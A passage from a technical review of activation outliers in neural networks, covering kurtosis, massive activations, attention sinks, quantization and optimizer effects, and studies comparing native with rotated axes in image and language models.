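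Muon throughout and Muon with the projection should both leave the scales as the main cause of outliers, yet their values differ by a factor of two. Each setting was run only once, so only the large differences in the table deserve much weight. The table also has no Adam model with a single scale and a projection. Elhage and colleagues found heavy tails in single-scale models trained with Adam, so changing the normalization alone is not enough to remove them. However, nobody has shown that the full recipe needs Muon inside the layers.

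The learning rates also differed, at 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. They aren't directly comparable because the two optimizers scale their steps differently. But He and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate reduces kurtosis under Adam, so Adam's kurtosis might have ended well below 1,818 at a lower rate.

### How extreme is 1,818?

Park and colleagues' plots show about 2,000 channels, which fits a width of 2,048, common in Llama-style models of this size. Excess kurtosis across 2,048 channels can be at most 2,043, so 1,818.56 would be 89% of the maximum. If that value were an average over tokens, a single channel would have to hold about 94% of a typical token's squared length.

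That seems too extreme, since Kaul and colleagues' ordinary model of the same width had a kurtosis of 352 for tokens after the first. Park and colleagues' formula doesn't specify which entries they averaged over, so they may have pooled all tokens or included the MLP's neurons, and either choice would change the ceiling. If they pooled all tokens, a few with very long vectors could account for much of the 1,818. The value of 0.04 is easier to interpret, because outlier channels, unequal channel scales and tokens with unusually long vectors would all have raised it.

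Muon may also lower kurtosis without changing how activations align with the axes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares the layers of GPT-2 Medium models trained with the two optimizers. Activations under Muon had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread more evenly over different directions. Rotating activations doesn't change their effective rank, so this result isn't evidence about alignment with the axes. But if less of each vector lies along one shared direction, there is less to concentrate in a single channel. Comparing each of Park and colleagues' models with a randomly rotated copy would help separate this effect from a change in alignment.

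### A trillion tokens, and attention sinks

Park and colleagues then trained two models on a trillion tokens each, one with the full recipe and one with ordinary Adam. The recipe model's excess kurtosis stayed low throughout. After simple rounding to 4 bits, the recipe model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks. The Adam model averaged 26.5%, about the same as several public models whose multiple-choice scores were close to guessing. Before rounding, the recipe model was slightly worse than the Adam model, at 44.4% against 45.9%.

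The recipe's model had more extreme values in its neurons than in its residual stream. In the plots of the inputs to the last MLP matrix in layer 22, the scale runs to 5,000 for the recipe and to 80 for the Adam model. Rotating the neurons before rounding also cut the recipe's 4-bit perplexity from 45.9 to 19.3, so large values on single neurons must have been hurting the 4-bit model's performance. The activation function privileges the neurons' axes whatever the optimizer does, so this is not a failure of Muon's symmetry.

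An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws attention mainly because a head must put its weight somewhere. One theory is that sinks cause outliers because the network grows extreme activations to push the scores of ordinary tokens far below the sink's. Park and colleagues found that the recipe model still had attention sinks even though it had no extreme activations. In the Adam model, the sink heads had large query and key values in a few channels, and most of their scores were strongly negative. In the recipe model, the large values were spread over many channels and the scores were more balanced.

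Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a head can give most tokens little weight either by scoring one token high or by scoring the others very low. Park and colleagues concluded that sinks don't inherently cause outliers. Their analysis of the heads is qualitative and covers one pair of models, but one clear example is enough to show that a sink can exist without outlier channels. This also helps explain why, in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models, softmax-1 alone lowered kurtosis at the first token but not at later ones.

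### Fewer outliers, worse rounding

Kurtosis looks like a poor guide to quantization in the rotated column of Park and colleagues' table. After the neurons are rotated, the Muon model with an excess kurtosis of 1,575 has a 4-bit perplexity of 15.8, while the one with an excess kurtosis of 67 has a perplexity of 34.1. The rotation does not change the stream's axes, so most of the damage from 4-bit quantization in the first model must have come from its neurons.

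Vlassis and colleagues tested whether activation outliers predict accuracy after rounding, using models trained with six optimizers. They compared models at equal loss to isolate the effect of rounding weights and activations to 4 bits. They measured outliers near the end of the network, mainly with the ratio of the largest to the median activation. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, yet Shampoo's models generally performed best after rounding. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.9% for Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon. Kurtosis was no better than the ratio at predicting accuracy.

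They separate the error in each layer's output into error inherited from earlier layers, new error from rounding the current layer, and an interaction between the two. The inherited error was the largest part nearly everywhere. An outlier statistic may predict how much new error a layer adds, but it can't predict how much later layers will amplify that error. Linear layers trained with Muon amplified error the most. Muon's update might explain this, because a matrix that responds strongly in many directions also passes on errors in many directions, whereas one dominated by a few directions dampens most errors.

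The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Muon without the other changes also collapsed at 4 bits in Park and colleagues' table, with a perplexity of 10,000. Shampoo had the largest outliers, which is harder to explain because He and colleagues found low kurtosis with a closely related optimizer. Part of the ranking may reflect differences in learning rate, since each optimizer used its own best rate and Vlassis and colleagues found that a higher rate increased the ratio under every optimizer.

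A correction notice has withdrawn the evidence in *Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) that Muon's advantage extends to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The paper had reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy at 4 bits than models fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks, but the training software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW. Any differences between the two groups, including in activation kurtosis, were therefore differences between two sets of AdamW runs. Noise produced an apparent advantage even with five repeats per group. The notice adds that quantizing the same model repeatedly can change its scores by several points.

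Weight kurtosis has also failed to predict rounding damage. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) follows one training run in which excess weight kurtosis rose from 1.2 to 27.9 and then fell, and 4-bit accuracy collapsed during the fall. The paper argues that this rules out outlier build-up as the cause. That is reasonable for weight outliers, but Park and colleagues' account concerns activations. Activations can have outlier channels even when the weights look nearly Gaussian, as Conjecture found in GPT-2.

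### Kurtosis as a warning sign

Researchers have also begun to track kurtosis while a model trains. Training in 8-bit floating point is faster than in 16-bit, but the format covers a narrow range of magnitudes, so outliers can cause small values to be lost here too. This can make training fail after weeks of running smoothly.

In one failed 8-bit run, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the attention layers' queries, keys and values departed from its normal pattern of slow, decelerating growth after about 3 billion tokens. The usual measurements showed the problem much later, as the size of the gradient didn't begin to spike consistently until 12 billion tokens and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. An engineer monitoring kurtosis could in principle have stopped the run about a fifth of the way to divergence.

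Using the statistic as an early warning of failed runs is promising, and it doesn't require any theory of features. But the evidence is mostly a comparison between one failed run and one successful run, made after the outcomes were known. A reliable warning would need a threshold chosen in advance and an estimate of how often successful runs cross it.

A design with low kurtosis can still diverge when trained in 8 bits. The Outlier Protected block of He and colleagues diverged early when Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran its attention calculations in 8 bits. They traced the failure to the block's learned scales for queries and keys, which grew out of control. Freezing those scales kept the model stable until about 42 billion tokens, when the learning rate began to fall and the loss diverged. Adding a normalization step to each layer's output prevented this divergence. With these changes,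 one of their models trained on 420 billion tokens without diverging, while none of the existing architectures they tested passed 20 billion.

In 4-bit training, an outlier's position matters as well as its size. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor, so a large value mainly reduces the precision of other values in its block. They tracked outliers in an ordinary transformer and in a model with linear attention, which does not use softmax. Large values moved from channel to channel early in training, but had settled into a few fixed "hot channels" by about step 15,000. McClendon and colleagues saw a similar early turnover in Pythia-410m.

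Kurtosis alone can't show whether a spike has moved from one channel to another, because moving the spike doesn't change the kurtosis. Researchers also have to record which channels have large activations. Dong and colleagues used that information to correct rounding errors in those channels, and they kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision. These two steps narrowed the loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

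They also found that kurtosis over a whole matrix could look moderate while some 16 by 16 blocks had very heavy tails. Suppose most of a matrix has entries of about 1, but one block has entries of about 0.1 apart from a single 1. That entry is ordinary for the matrix as a whole, but it is ten times the typical size within its block and sets the scale for the block's other entries.

Within such a block, an isolated spike can produce a much higher kurtosis than a permanently large channel. The maximum for 256 entries is 254, which requires a single spike. A permanently large channel fills one column of 16 entries, and even if all the other entries are zero, the kurtosis is only about 14.

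### Lowering kurtosis on purpose

One remedy for outliers that make rounding harder is to remove them with rotations after training. QuaRot uses randomized Hadamard matrices, and SpinQuant learns its rotations by testing how well the rounded model predicts text. The method in *KurTail* aims for near-uniform activations, which have low kurtosis, and optimizing for this target takes less compute.

A uniform distribution suits rounding because it wastes few of the available levels, and 4 bits provide only 16. The largest of 2,048 Gaussian values is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, so 16 equal intervals must each span about 0.45 standard deviations. Uniform values never go beyond 1.73 standard deviations, so the intervals can be about half as wide. *KurTail* adds that the rounding error of a uniform distribution is less sensitive to the exact step size.

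Rotations recovered nearly all the performance that Park and colleagues' Adam model lost to simple 4-bit rounding. After a trillion tokens of training, the model's perplexity was 14,476 with simple rounding, 16.6 with QuaRot, and 14.9 with SpinQuant. The recipe model's perplexity was 14.4 with QuaRot and 13.7 with SpinQuant. Preventing outliers during training still helped when rotations were used, but far less than it did with simple rounding.

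Low kurtosis produced by a rotation is not evidence about how the model represents features, because engineers chose the axes in which it is measured. Anyone who knows the rotation can undo it and recover the outlier channels. Kurtosis in the native axes is still high and still reflects the effects of training.

Penalizing kurtosis during training, as Nrusimha and colleagues did in 2024, is harder to interpret because it can change what the network learns. For uncentred kurtosis $\kappa$ and mean squared activation $m$, the slope with respect to one channel is

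$$\frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial x_j}=\frac{4x_j}{d\,m^2}\bigl(x_j^2-\kappa m\bigr).$$

A kurtosis penalty therefore shrinks channels larger than $\sqrt{\kappa m}$ and enlarges the rest. With a spike of 20 among 1,280 channels of unit noise, this threshold is about 10, so the penalty acts almost entirely on the outlier.

The network can lower the penalized kurtosis by removing the large component or by spreading it over many channels. Spreading it need not worsen predictions, because a transformer's function hardly depends on the stream's axes. A low penalized kurtosis may therefore reflect little more than a learned rotation. The penalty also creates a privileged basis, because it treats the native axes differently from all others.

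Park and colleagues reached 0.04 without penalizing kurtosis or choosing a rotation to lower it, so their value is more informative. There are also no outlier channels to dominate the measurement. Suppose the value describes the residual stream, and that part of each vector comes from aligned features, one per channel. Suppose also that each feature is active on 1% of tokens, at +1 or −1 times a common strength. Alone, these features would have an excess kurtosis of 97. If they supplied a fraction $q$ of the variance and the rest were Gaussian, the total excess would be $97q^2$, so a value of 0.04 limits $q$ to about 2%. A stream made mostly of sparse features on single channels is therefore very unlikely in that model, though aligned features with Gaussian activations would give the same value.

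## Separating the size of outliers from their position

An excess kurtosis near zero rules out most kinds of outlier, but a higher value does not show where the large activations are. They may lie in an outlier channel, which is large at nearly every token, or they may be massive activations, which are extreme values in a fixed channel at only one or a few tokens.

### Two streams with the same kurtosis

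*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the second kind. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. For a short text, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B had about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2. Only four were massive, the largest around 2,000, and all four were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had two, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781, both at the first token.

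With 5,120 channels, those two values give the first token of LLaMA2-13B a kurtosis of about 3,070. If the other tokens in a text of 4,096 have Gaussian activations, the average over tokens is only 3.7. A stream without massive activations, in which one channel is 8 standard deviations from zero at every token, also has an average of 3.7, so the averaged kurtosis doesn't distinguish the two streams. Pooling all the entries instead gives the massive activations too much weight. The second stream still scores 3.7, but the first scores more than 600,000 because two entries out of 21 million contribute nearly all of the sum of fourth powers.

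*From Attention to Activation* splits kurtosis by position, which separates the two cases if the researcher looks at the right position. *House of Cards* (2024) finds that the massive activations in Mistral-7B occur at the first full stop, and at the first token only when the text begins with a special start marker. McClendon and colleagues therefore search for the position with the largest activations before taking measurements there.

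LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier channels and LLaMA2-13B has 25 by the definition of Dettmers and colleagues, and none of them carries massive activations. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also has outlier channels but no massive activations. But *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* shows that the two overlap in Qwen3-235B, where channel 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses "massive activations" differently, for channels of image generators that are large across all tokens.

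Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its massive activations. Setting the four in LLaMA2-7B to zero, in the layer where they first appear, made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four activations of median size had no effect, and neither did fixing the massive ones at their average over 100 texts. The model therefore depends on these values but hardly uses them to carry information about the text. Sun and colleagues concluded that the massive activations act as constant biases, mainly in attention, where the tokens that have them become attention sinks. When they gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value to serve as a bias, the massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same.

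### Where each kind arises

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, tracked both kinds of outlier through LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models, one operation at a time. Massive activations start in an early MLP. LLaMA and Qwen use gated MLPs, which multiply two hidden vectors entry by entry before applying $W_{out}$, and the extreme values first appear in this product. $W_{out}$ then writes them to the residual stream, the residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and the last layers cancel them. In LLaMA2-13B, an early layer produces −1,211 in channel 4743, and the last two layers produce 415 and 824 in the same channel, which add up to 1,239.

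Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the same few channels become large together. For tokens with massive activations, the early MLP roughly squares the part of its input that lies along one direction and multiplies the result by a very large factor in a few channels. Those channels share nearly the same trigger direction, so they rise together in fixed proportions. The first token reliably reaches that direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models they examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single fixed channel of the MLP's input.

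Raman and colleagues instead trace outlier channels to normalization, and find that its learned per-channel scales add more of them. But they looked for these channels in the normalized input to attention, not in the residual stream, and the two can differ greatly. In one model from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, channel 304 dominates the residual stream, but its normalization scale falls as low as 0.004, while most other channels' scales stay near 1. Kurtosis would be high before normalization and could be low after it.

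Raman and colleagues also found that zeroing the massive values in the gated product barely changed the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B (4.36 to 4.37), while zeroing them just after $W_{out}$ raised it above a million. They concluded that most massive activations can be removed with almost no effect on performance. The two results are hard to reconcile because only $W_{out}$ separates the two points. If the first intervention had eliminated the large values downstream, it should have done as much damage as the second. It may have left enough of them in place for the model to keep working. Replacing the values after $W_{out}$ with the mean of the whole tensor, rather than each value's own mean, was also disastrous. This difference in means may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2024 result.

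### A protected stream for the answer

Vemula used a new architecture to test whether massive activations are a by-product of the residual stream's design. In an ordinary residual stream, layers use the stream as scratch space, and the final prediction is also read from it. Training may produce massive activations because the model needs something stable in a stream that every layer changes. If so, a separate stream for the final prediction should make massive activations unnecessary.

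Vemula's model carries two vectors per token, a scratch stream $D$ and a protected stream $C$. Each layer reads $D$ with a small learned amount of $C$ mixed in, erases part of $D$ along a learned direction, and writes its output to $D$. It then updates the protected stream:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

The gate $c_\ell$ lies between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. Layers can add to $C$ but can't erase from it. Over training, the contribution of $D$ to the final prediction shrinks to zero, so the finished model predicts from $C$ alone. At particular gate settings, the design reduces to an ordinary transformer, and Vemula confirmed that the two models' outputs then agree to within 0.001.

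Vemula measured the size of outliers by excess kurtosis and their structure by three other statistics: the fixed-dimension ratio (largest channel to median channel), persistence, and first-token concentration, which is above 1 if the most prominent channel is stronger at the first token. Persistence is the share of layers in which that channel is the largest. These are the results for models with 290 million parameters:

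| Stream | Ratio | Persistence | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with QK-Norm | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |

Perplexity was between 55 and 58 for all the models. The protected stream's ratio was a quarter of the standard model's and close to that of the model with QK-Norm (query-key normalization), but its concentration was more than three times the standard model's. The outlier became smaller and more concentrated on the first token. At 160 million parameters, the ratio fell from 34 to 13, and the protected stream had a concentration of 3.04. Vemula concluded that the model rebuilds massive activations in whichever stream it predicts from, and that they are therefore probably functional.

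Multiplying the ratio by the concentration gives a rough size for the outlier at the first token, relative to a typical channel's average. This size is about 29 in the standard model and 24 in the protected stream, so most of the shrinkage was at the other tokens.

These outliers also look different from those in LLaMA2. If channel 4743 of LLaMA2-13B had a value of 1,264 at the first of 4,096 tokens and ordinary values elsewhere, its concentration would be about 1,600. Its fixed-dimension ratio would be only 1.7, because averaging over tokens dilutes a single extreme value. A concentration of 1.01 with a ratio of 28.3 indicates an outlier channel whose values are about as large at the first token as elsewhere. The standard model at this size therefore had no first-token outlier for the protected stream to rebuild.

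Re-emergence is weak evidence of function for other reasons too. The outlier occupies channel 22 in both of the new model's streams, and $P$ starts as the identity, so the protected stream may have received a copy of whatever arose in the scratch stream. The sparsity result also has a simple explanation. The penalty favors closed gates, and when $c_\ell$ is near zero, $C$ barely changes from one layer to the next, so the same channel stays the largest and persistence rises automatically.

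Vemula kept the optimizer, the normalization before each layer and softmax attention, so outliers would also be expected to reappear if they are by-products of Adam or of normalization. The experiment counts against one version of the by-product view, in which the stream's double role causes the outliers. Training the same design with a different optimizer would test whether the optimizer causes them. Zeroing channel 22 only in the protected stream would show whether the trained model depends on it there. Vemula trained each configuration once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

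### By-products or useful parts?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues have the strongest evidence for the by-product view. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. In the table, "heads with a sink" is the share of attention heads that put a large part of their attention on the first token.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
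|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Normalize each layer's output as well | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, but normalize only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on attention, per channel | 10.0 | 5% | 202 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The largest activation fell as much as fortyfold without worsening perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute massive activations to the standard design, which normalizes each layer's input but doesn't limit the size of its output.

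The Dynamic Tanh row conflicts with *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, where the same replacement raised the loss by about 0.25. Learning rates may explain the difference. That study trained its ordinary model at 0.0043, but its Dynamic Tanh version converged only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003. Removing normalization may have little effect on the loss only when the learning rate is low enough for training to be stable without it.

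By contrast, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that massive activations are useful during training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients flow back to it. In a baseline model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient was typically about 40 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm shrinks gradients roughly in proportion to the length of the vector it normalizes, so a very long first-token vector protects the earlier layers from these large gradients.

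To test this, they multiplied each value vector $v$ (the content that attention passes on from a token) by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2+C)$, where $C$ is a learned positive number. First tokens usually have small value vectors, so the change weakens the gradients that reach them. The gradient ratio fell from 40 to 5.6 and the massive activations shrank substantially, but the attention sinks remained. A control that altered the gradients but not the forward computation had a similar effect. This control is the most convincing part of the study because it isolates the proposed cause.

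Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that massive activations also help networks resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. The activations appeared in their networks at about the same time as this resistance. An attack on a small GPT left 59% of its predictions unchanged. This fell to 2% when they zeroed the four largest activations, but only to 57% when they zeroed four random ones. Zeroing the four largest also reduced accuracy without any attack from 63% to 26%, so the damage was not specific to robustness. Like the 2024 zeroing experiment, this shows that the trained network relies on these activations, but a network trained without them might have done just as well.

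Some evidence in this dispute concerns only attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which the model must output zero until a trigger appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that removing sinks entirely hurts performance, while moderately weakening them helps. Since sinks can exist without outliers, as Park and colleagues' model showed, neither result shows that large activations are necessary. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar separation in small models, where a design that lets layers selectively read earlier layers' outputs cut the largest activations by 60% without reducing attention to the sink.

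The two views are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Massive activations may serve a useful function in a standard transformer and still be unnecessary in one that has another way to serve it, such as a gate or weaker gradients at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues themselves describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the model.

### What kurtosis can add

A high kurtosis can't settle the dispute, because both views predict it in standard models. Kurtosis also depends on how a vector's length is distributed across channels, not on its total length. In Pythia-410m, which has 1,024 channels, McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. The token's kurtosis therefore rose from at most 310 to at least 335, while the vector's total length peaked and then declined.

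Low kurtosis is more informative, because the functions proposed for outliers don't require them to be concentrated in single channels. The protection that Chen and colleagues describe depends on the length of the whole vector, which a rotation leaves unchanged. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a model with 51 million parameters by enlarging either one channel or sixteen, increasing the vector's root-mean-square size by the same amount. Further training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other. If a model performs normally with long first-token vectors and a kurtosis near 3, the large component may still be useful, but it doesn't have to lie along an axis for the model to work well.

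The largest activation alone can't always distinguish a component that has disappeared from one that has spread across many channels. A component of length 3,818 spread randomly over 4,096 channels would add about 60 to a typical channel and a little over 200 to the largest. The gated model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues has a largest activation of 202, which is consistent with either case. Measuring both the kurtosis and the length of the first token's activations would distinguish them.

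## Comparing native axes with rotated axes, 2023 to 2026

Even a very high kurtosis does not show whether a network's axes mean anything, or whether a second network would develop the same ones. Several groups have tested this more directly by rotating a trained layer and measuring the drop in the network's accuracy, or in how well its units match another network's units, brain responses, or labelled properties of the input.

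Comparing two networks can reveal when independent Gaussian features align with channels, which kurtosis does not detect. Suppose two networks carry the same 1,280 independent Gaussian features, equally strong and one per channel, but in a different order. Each channel in the first network has a match in the second with a correlation of 1. If we randomly rotate one network's axes, each channel's best match has a correlation of only about 0.10.

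### Rotating a trained layer

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, used a small image classifier trained with SGD to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained the later layers. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

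Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy. The error grew with the number of rotated layers, and it was about as high as when those layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also increased the error, especially when the layer was deep in the network.

Retraining the later layers can't repair this. Suppose two images give a pair of neurons the values (2, 1) and (1, 2). ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the next layer can tell the images apart. Rotating by 180 degrees gives (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0) for both images, so the difference is lost. A random rotation of a wide layer is less drastic, but it still changes which information the nonlinear function removes.

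Elhage and colleagues' transformers trained normally with built-in rotations because no coordinate-wise nonlinear function came between a rotation and the matrix that could absorb it, and that matrix was free to adjust. The same was true of the scene classifier that Zhou and colleagues retrained on a rotated layer. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the nonlinear function came straight after the rotation, and the weights before it were frozen.

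The result is therefore good evidence that a layer's trained weights fit the axes of its nonlinear function. It doesn't show that only one set of axes would have worked, because the rotated layer could have cancelled the rotation exactly if it had been free to train.

### Activations follow the nonlinearity

Bird's image-reconstruction networks, whose activations followed the activation function's directions and not the native axes, address that second point. Bird applied tanh, a smooth function that limits large values, along rotated axes. The method for finding out where the activations lie, called the Spotlight Resonance Method, works as follows:

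1. Choose two of the directions that the activation function privileges. Together they define a plane.
2. Place a probe vector along the first direction and turn it through a full circle in that plane.
3. At each angle, record the share of activation vectors whose cosine with the probe is at least 0.9, which means that they lie within about 26 degrees of it.
4. Repeat for every pair of privileged directions, and compare the resulting curves with those that the privileged directions themselves would produce.

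If activations cluster along the privileged directions, the share of activations inside the cone rises each time the probe passes one of those directions, whereas the curve is flat if activations are spread evenly across directions. The cone is so narrow that, in 24 dimensions, a uniformly random vector falls inside it less than once in a billion draws.

Before a network with 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions learned to reconstruct handwritten digits, its curves were almost flat. After training, they rose and fell in step with the reference. The clustering varied between planes, with up to about 90% of the data inside the cone in some and almost none in many others. In a smaller network, Bird swept the same probe through planes defined by random directions, by the native axes and by the privileged directions. Only the privileged directions gave a clear signal, though the native axes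 produced one small peak.

Bird designed the experiments to exclude other causes of the clustering. The networks had no normalization, their initial weights came from a Gaussian, and they trained with momentum gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The measured layer had no activation function before it, so the clustering was not simply a result of tanh squeezing the values. Training had adjusted the weights to place activations where the next function would affect them in a particular way.

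Clustering along a direction does not show that the direction is meaningful. Bird found a few privileged directions that seemed to correspond to recognizable properties of photographs. One was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which might reflect the amount of sky or water in the picture. But Bird picked these examples by hand, and other directions showed no similar pattern.

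### Do separately trained networks share axes?

Two studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about whether networks with different starting weights develop the same neurons. When researchers reorder the neurons of two networks to match and then average the weights, the averaged network often works surprisingly well, and it works better for wider networks. Many researchers took this to suggest that wide networks learn nearly the same neurons. Brown and colleagues tested this inference by pairing the neurons of two networks one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total covariance.

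The pairing score did not support that idea, since it stayed nearly constant as Brown and colleagues widened a ResNet-20 by a factor of up to 32. Wide networks also averaged better without reordering and degraded less when averaged with an untrained network. Brown and colleagues concluded that much of the improvement comes from wide networks being more tolerant of noise. Except at the narrowest widths, two untrained networks had better-matched neurons than two trained ones, which Brown and colleagues took as evidence against a shared basis.

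Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared networks that could differ in size. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between neuron $i$ of one network and neuron $j$ of the other over the same images. Their score is

$$s=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}\ge 0$ is the weight on that pair. With $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons in the two networks, each neuron in the first has a total weight of $1/N_x$ and each in the second has $1/N_y$. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

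The equal weights prevent a large network from scoring as similar to every other network. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six neurons, three copied from X and three from Y. Matching each neuron in X or Y to its most similar neuron in Z gives both networks a perfect score. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in the network being compared.

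Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated only one of the two networks, using the same fractional powers of a random rotation as Bau and colleagues. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers, whether the networks differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet-20 and VGG16) or training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Khosla and Williams concluded that networks converge on similar but not identical axes.

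The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, which differ in more than their axes. Neurons in an untrained layer probably respond to simple properties such as brightness, so many of them vary together and good matches are easy to find. Training makes the neurons more varied, so the average match can get worse even if the axes become more meaningful. Khosla and Williams used rotation, which changes only the axes, so their baseline is better for deciding whether the axes matter. Brown and colleagues' result still shows that the agreement is far from complete.

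Brown and colleagues also froze the first two blocks of a trained network and trained new upper layers from a different random start. The new layers' neurons matched the original's much better than when the whole network was trained separately, in both a convolutional network and an image transformer. Much of the disagreement between separately trained networks may therefore begin in their early layers. Brown and colleagues had suspected that a linear residual stream carries the early axes to later layers, but removing the nonlinear functions from a ResNet's stream made little difference.

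### Are shared axes useful?

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the shared axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that either raised or lowered their soft-matching score with one layer of a reference network. For every layer, the classifiers that matched the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger for deeper layers.

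This is weaker evidence than it looks, because soft matching depends on the geometry of a representation as well as its axes. A classifier can lower its score either by rotating its axes away from those of the reference network or by failing to represent what that network represents. Likewise, raising the score amounts to copying a network that already solves the task. A fairer test would change the axes while keeping the distances between activation vectors the same.

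In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, the same research group (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found consistent axes between individuals' brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sounds. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than other axes.

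In brain comparisons, the choice of measure can change the conclusion, because a measure that ignores rotation can't detect differences in the axes. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear regression, which can combine a network's units freely, hardly distinguished the networks or the brain's three visual pathways. With soft matching, which depends on the native axes, convolutional networks fitted the pathway for object recognition better than transformers did, and all four networks fitted that pathway better than the other two. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* uses a different measure tied to the native axes, because standard measures had indicated high alignment with every pathway.

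### Twelve language models

All these image networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, so one would expect their axes to matter. There is less reason to expect this of a language model's residual stream. De Varda and colleagues compared native and rotated axes in the residual streams of twelve language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three of the models were Mamba models, which do not use attention.

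They paired each unit of a target with the channel that had the highest absolute correlation with it. They then measured each pair's correlation on new sentences or words, averaged over units and layers, and repeated the procedure after each of ten random rotations. Several target units could share a channel, as in the simpler scheme that Khosla and Williams criticized, but this matters little here because rotating a model does not change its width.

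The first comparison used 627 sentences and paired Pythia-160M with the eleven other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. A full rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but appeared in all twelve pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. The second Pythia had the highest correlation with the first, at 0.30, but lost about as much under rotation as the other models did. Sharing an architecture therefore improved the overall match without making the axes noticeably more important.

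The next targets were brain scans of people reading the same sentences, in two experiments, and five sets of linguistic properties.

| Target | Native minus rotated correlation | Models with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
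| Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
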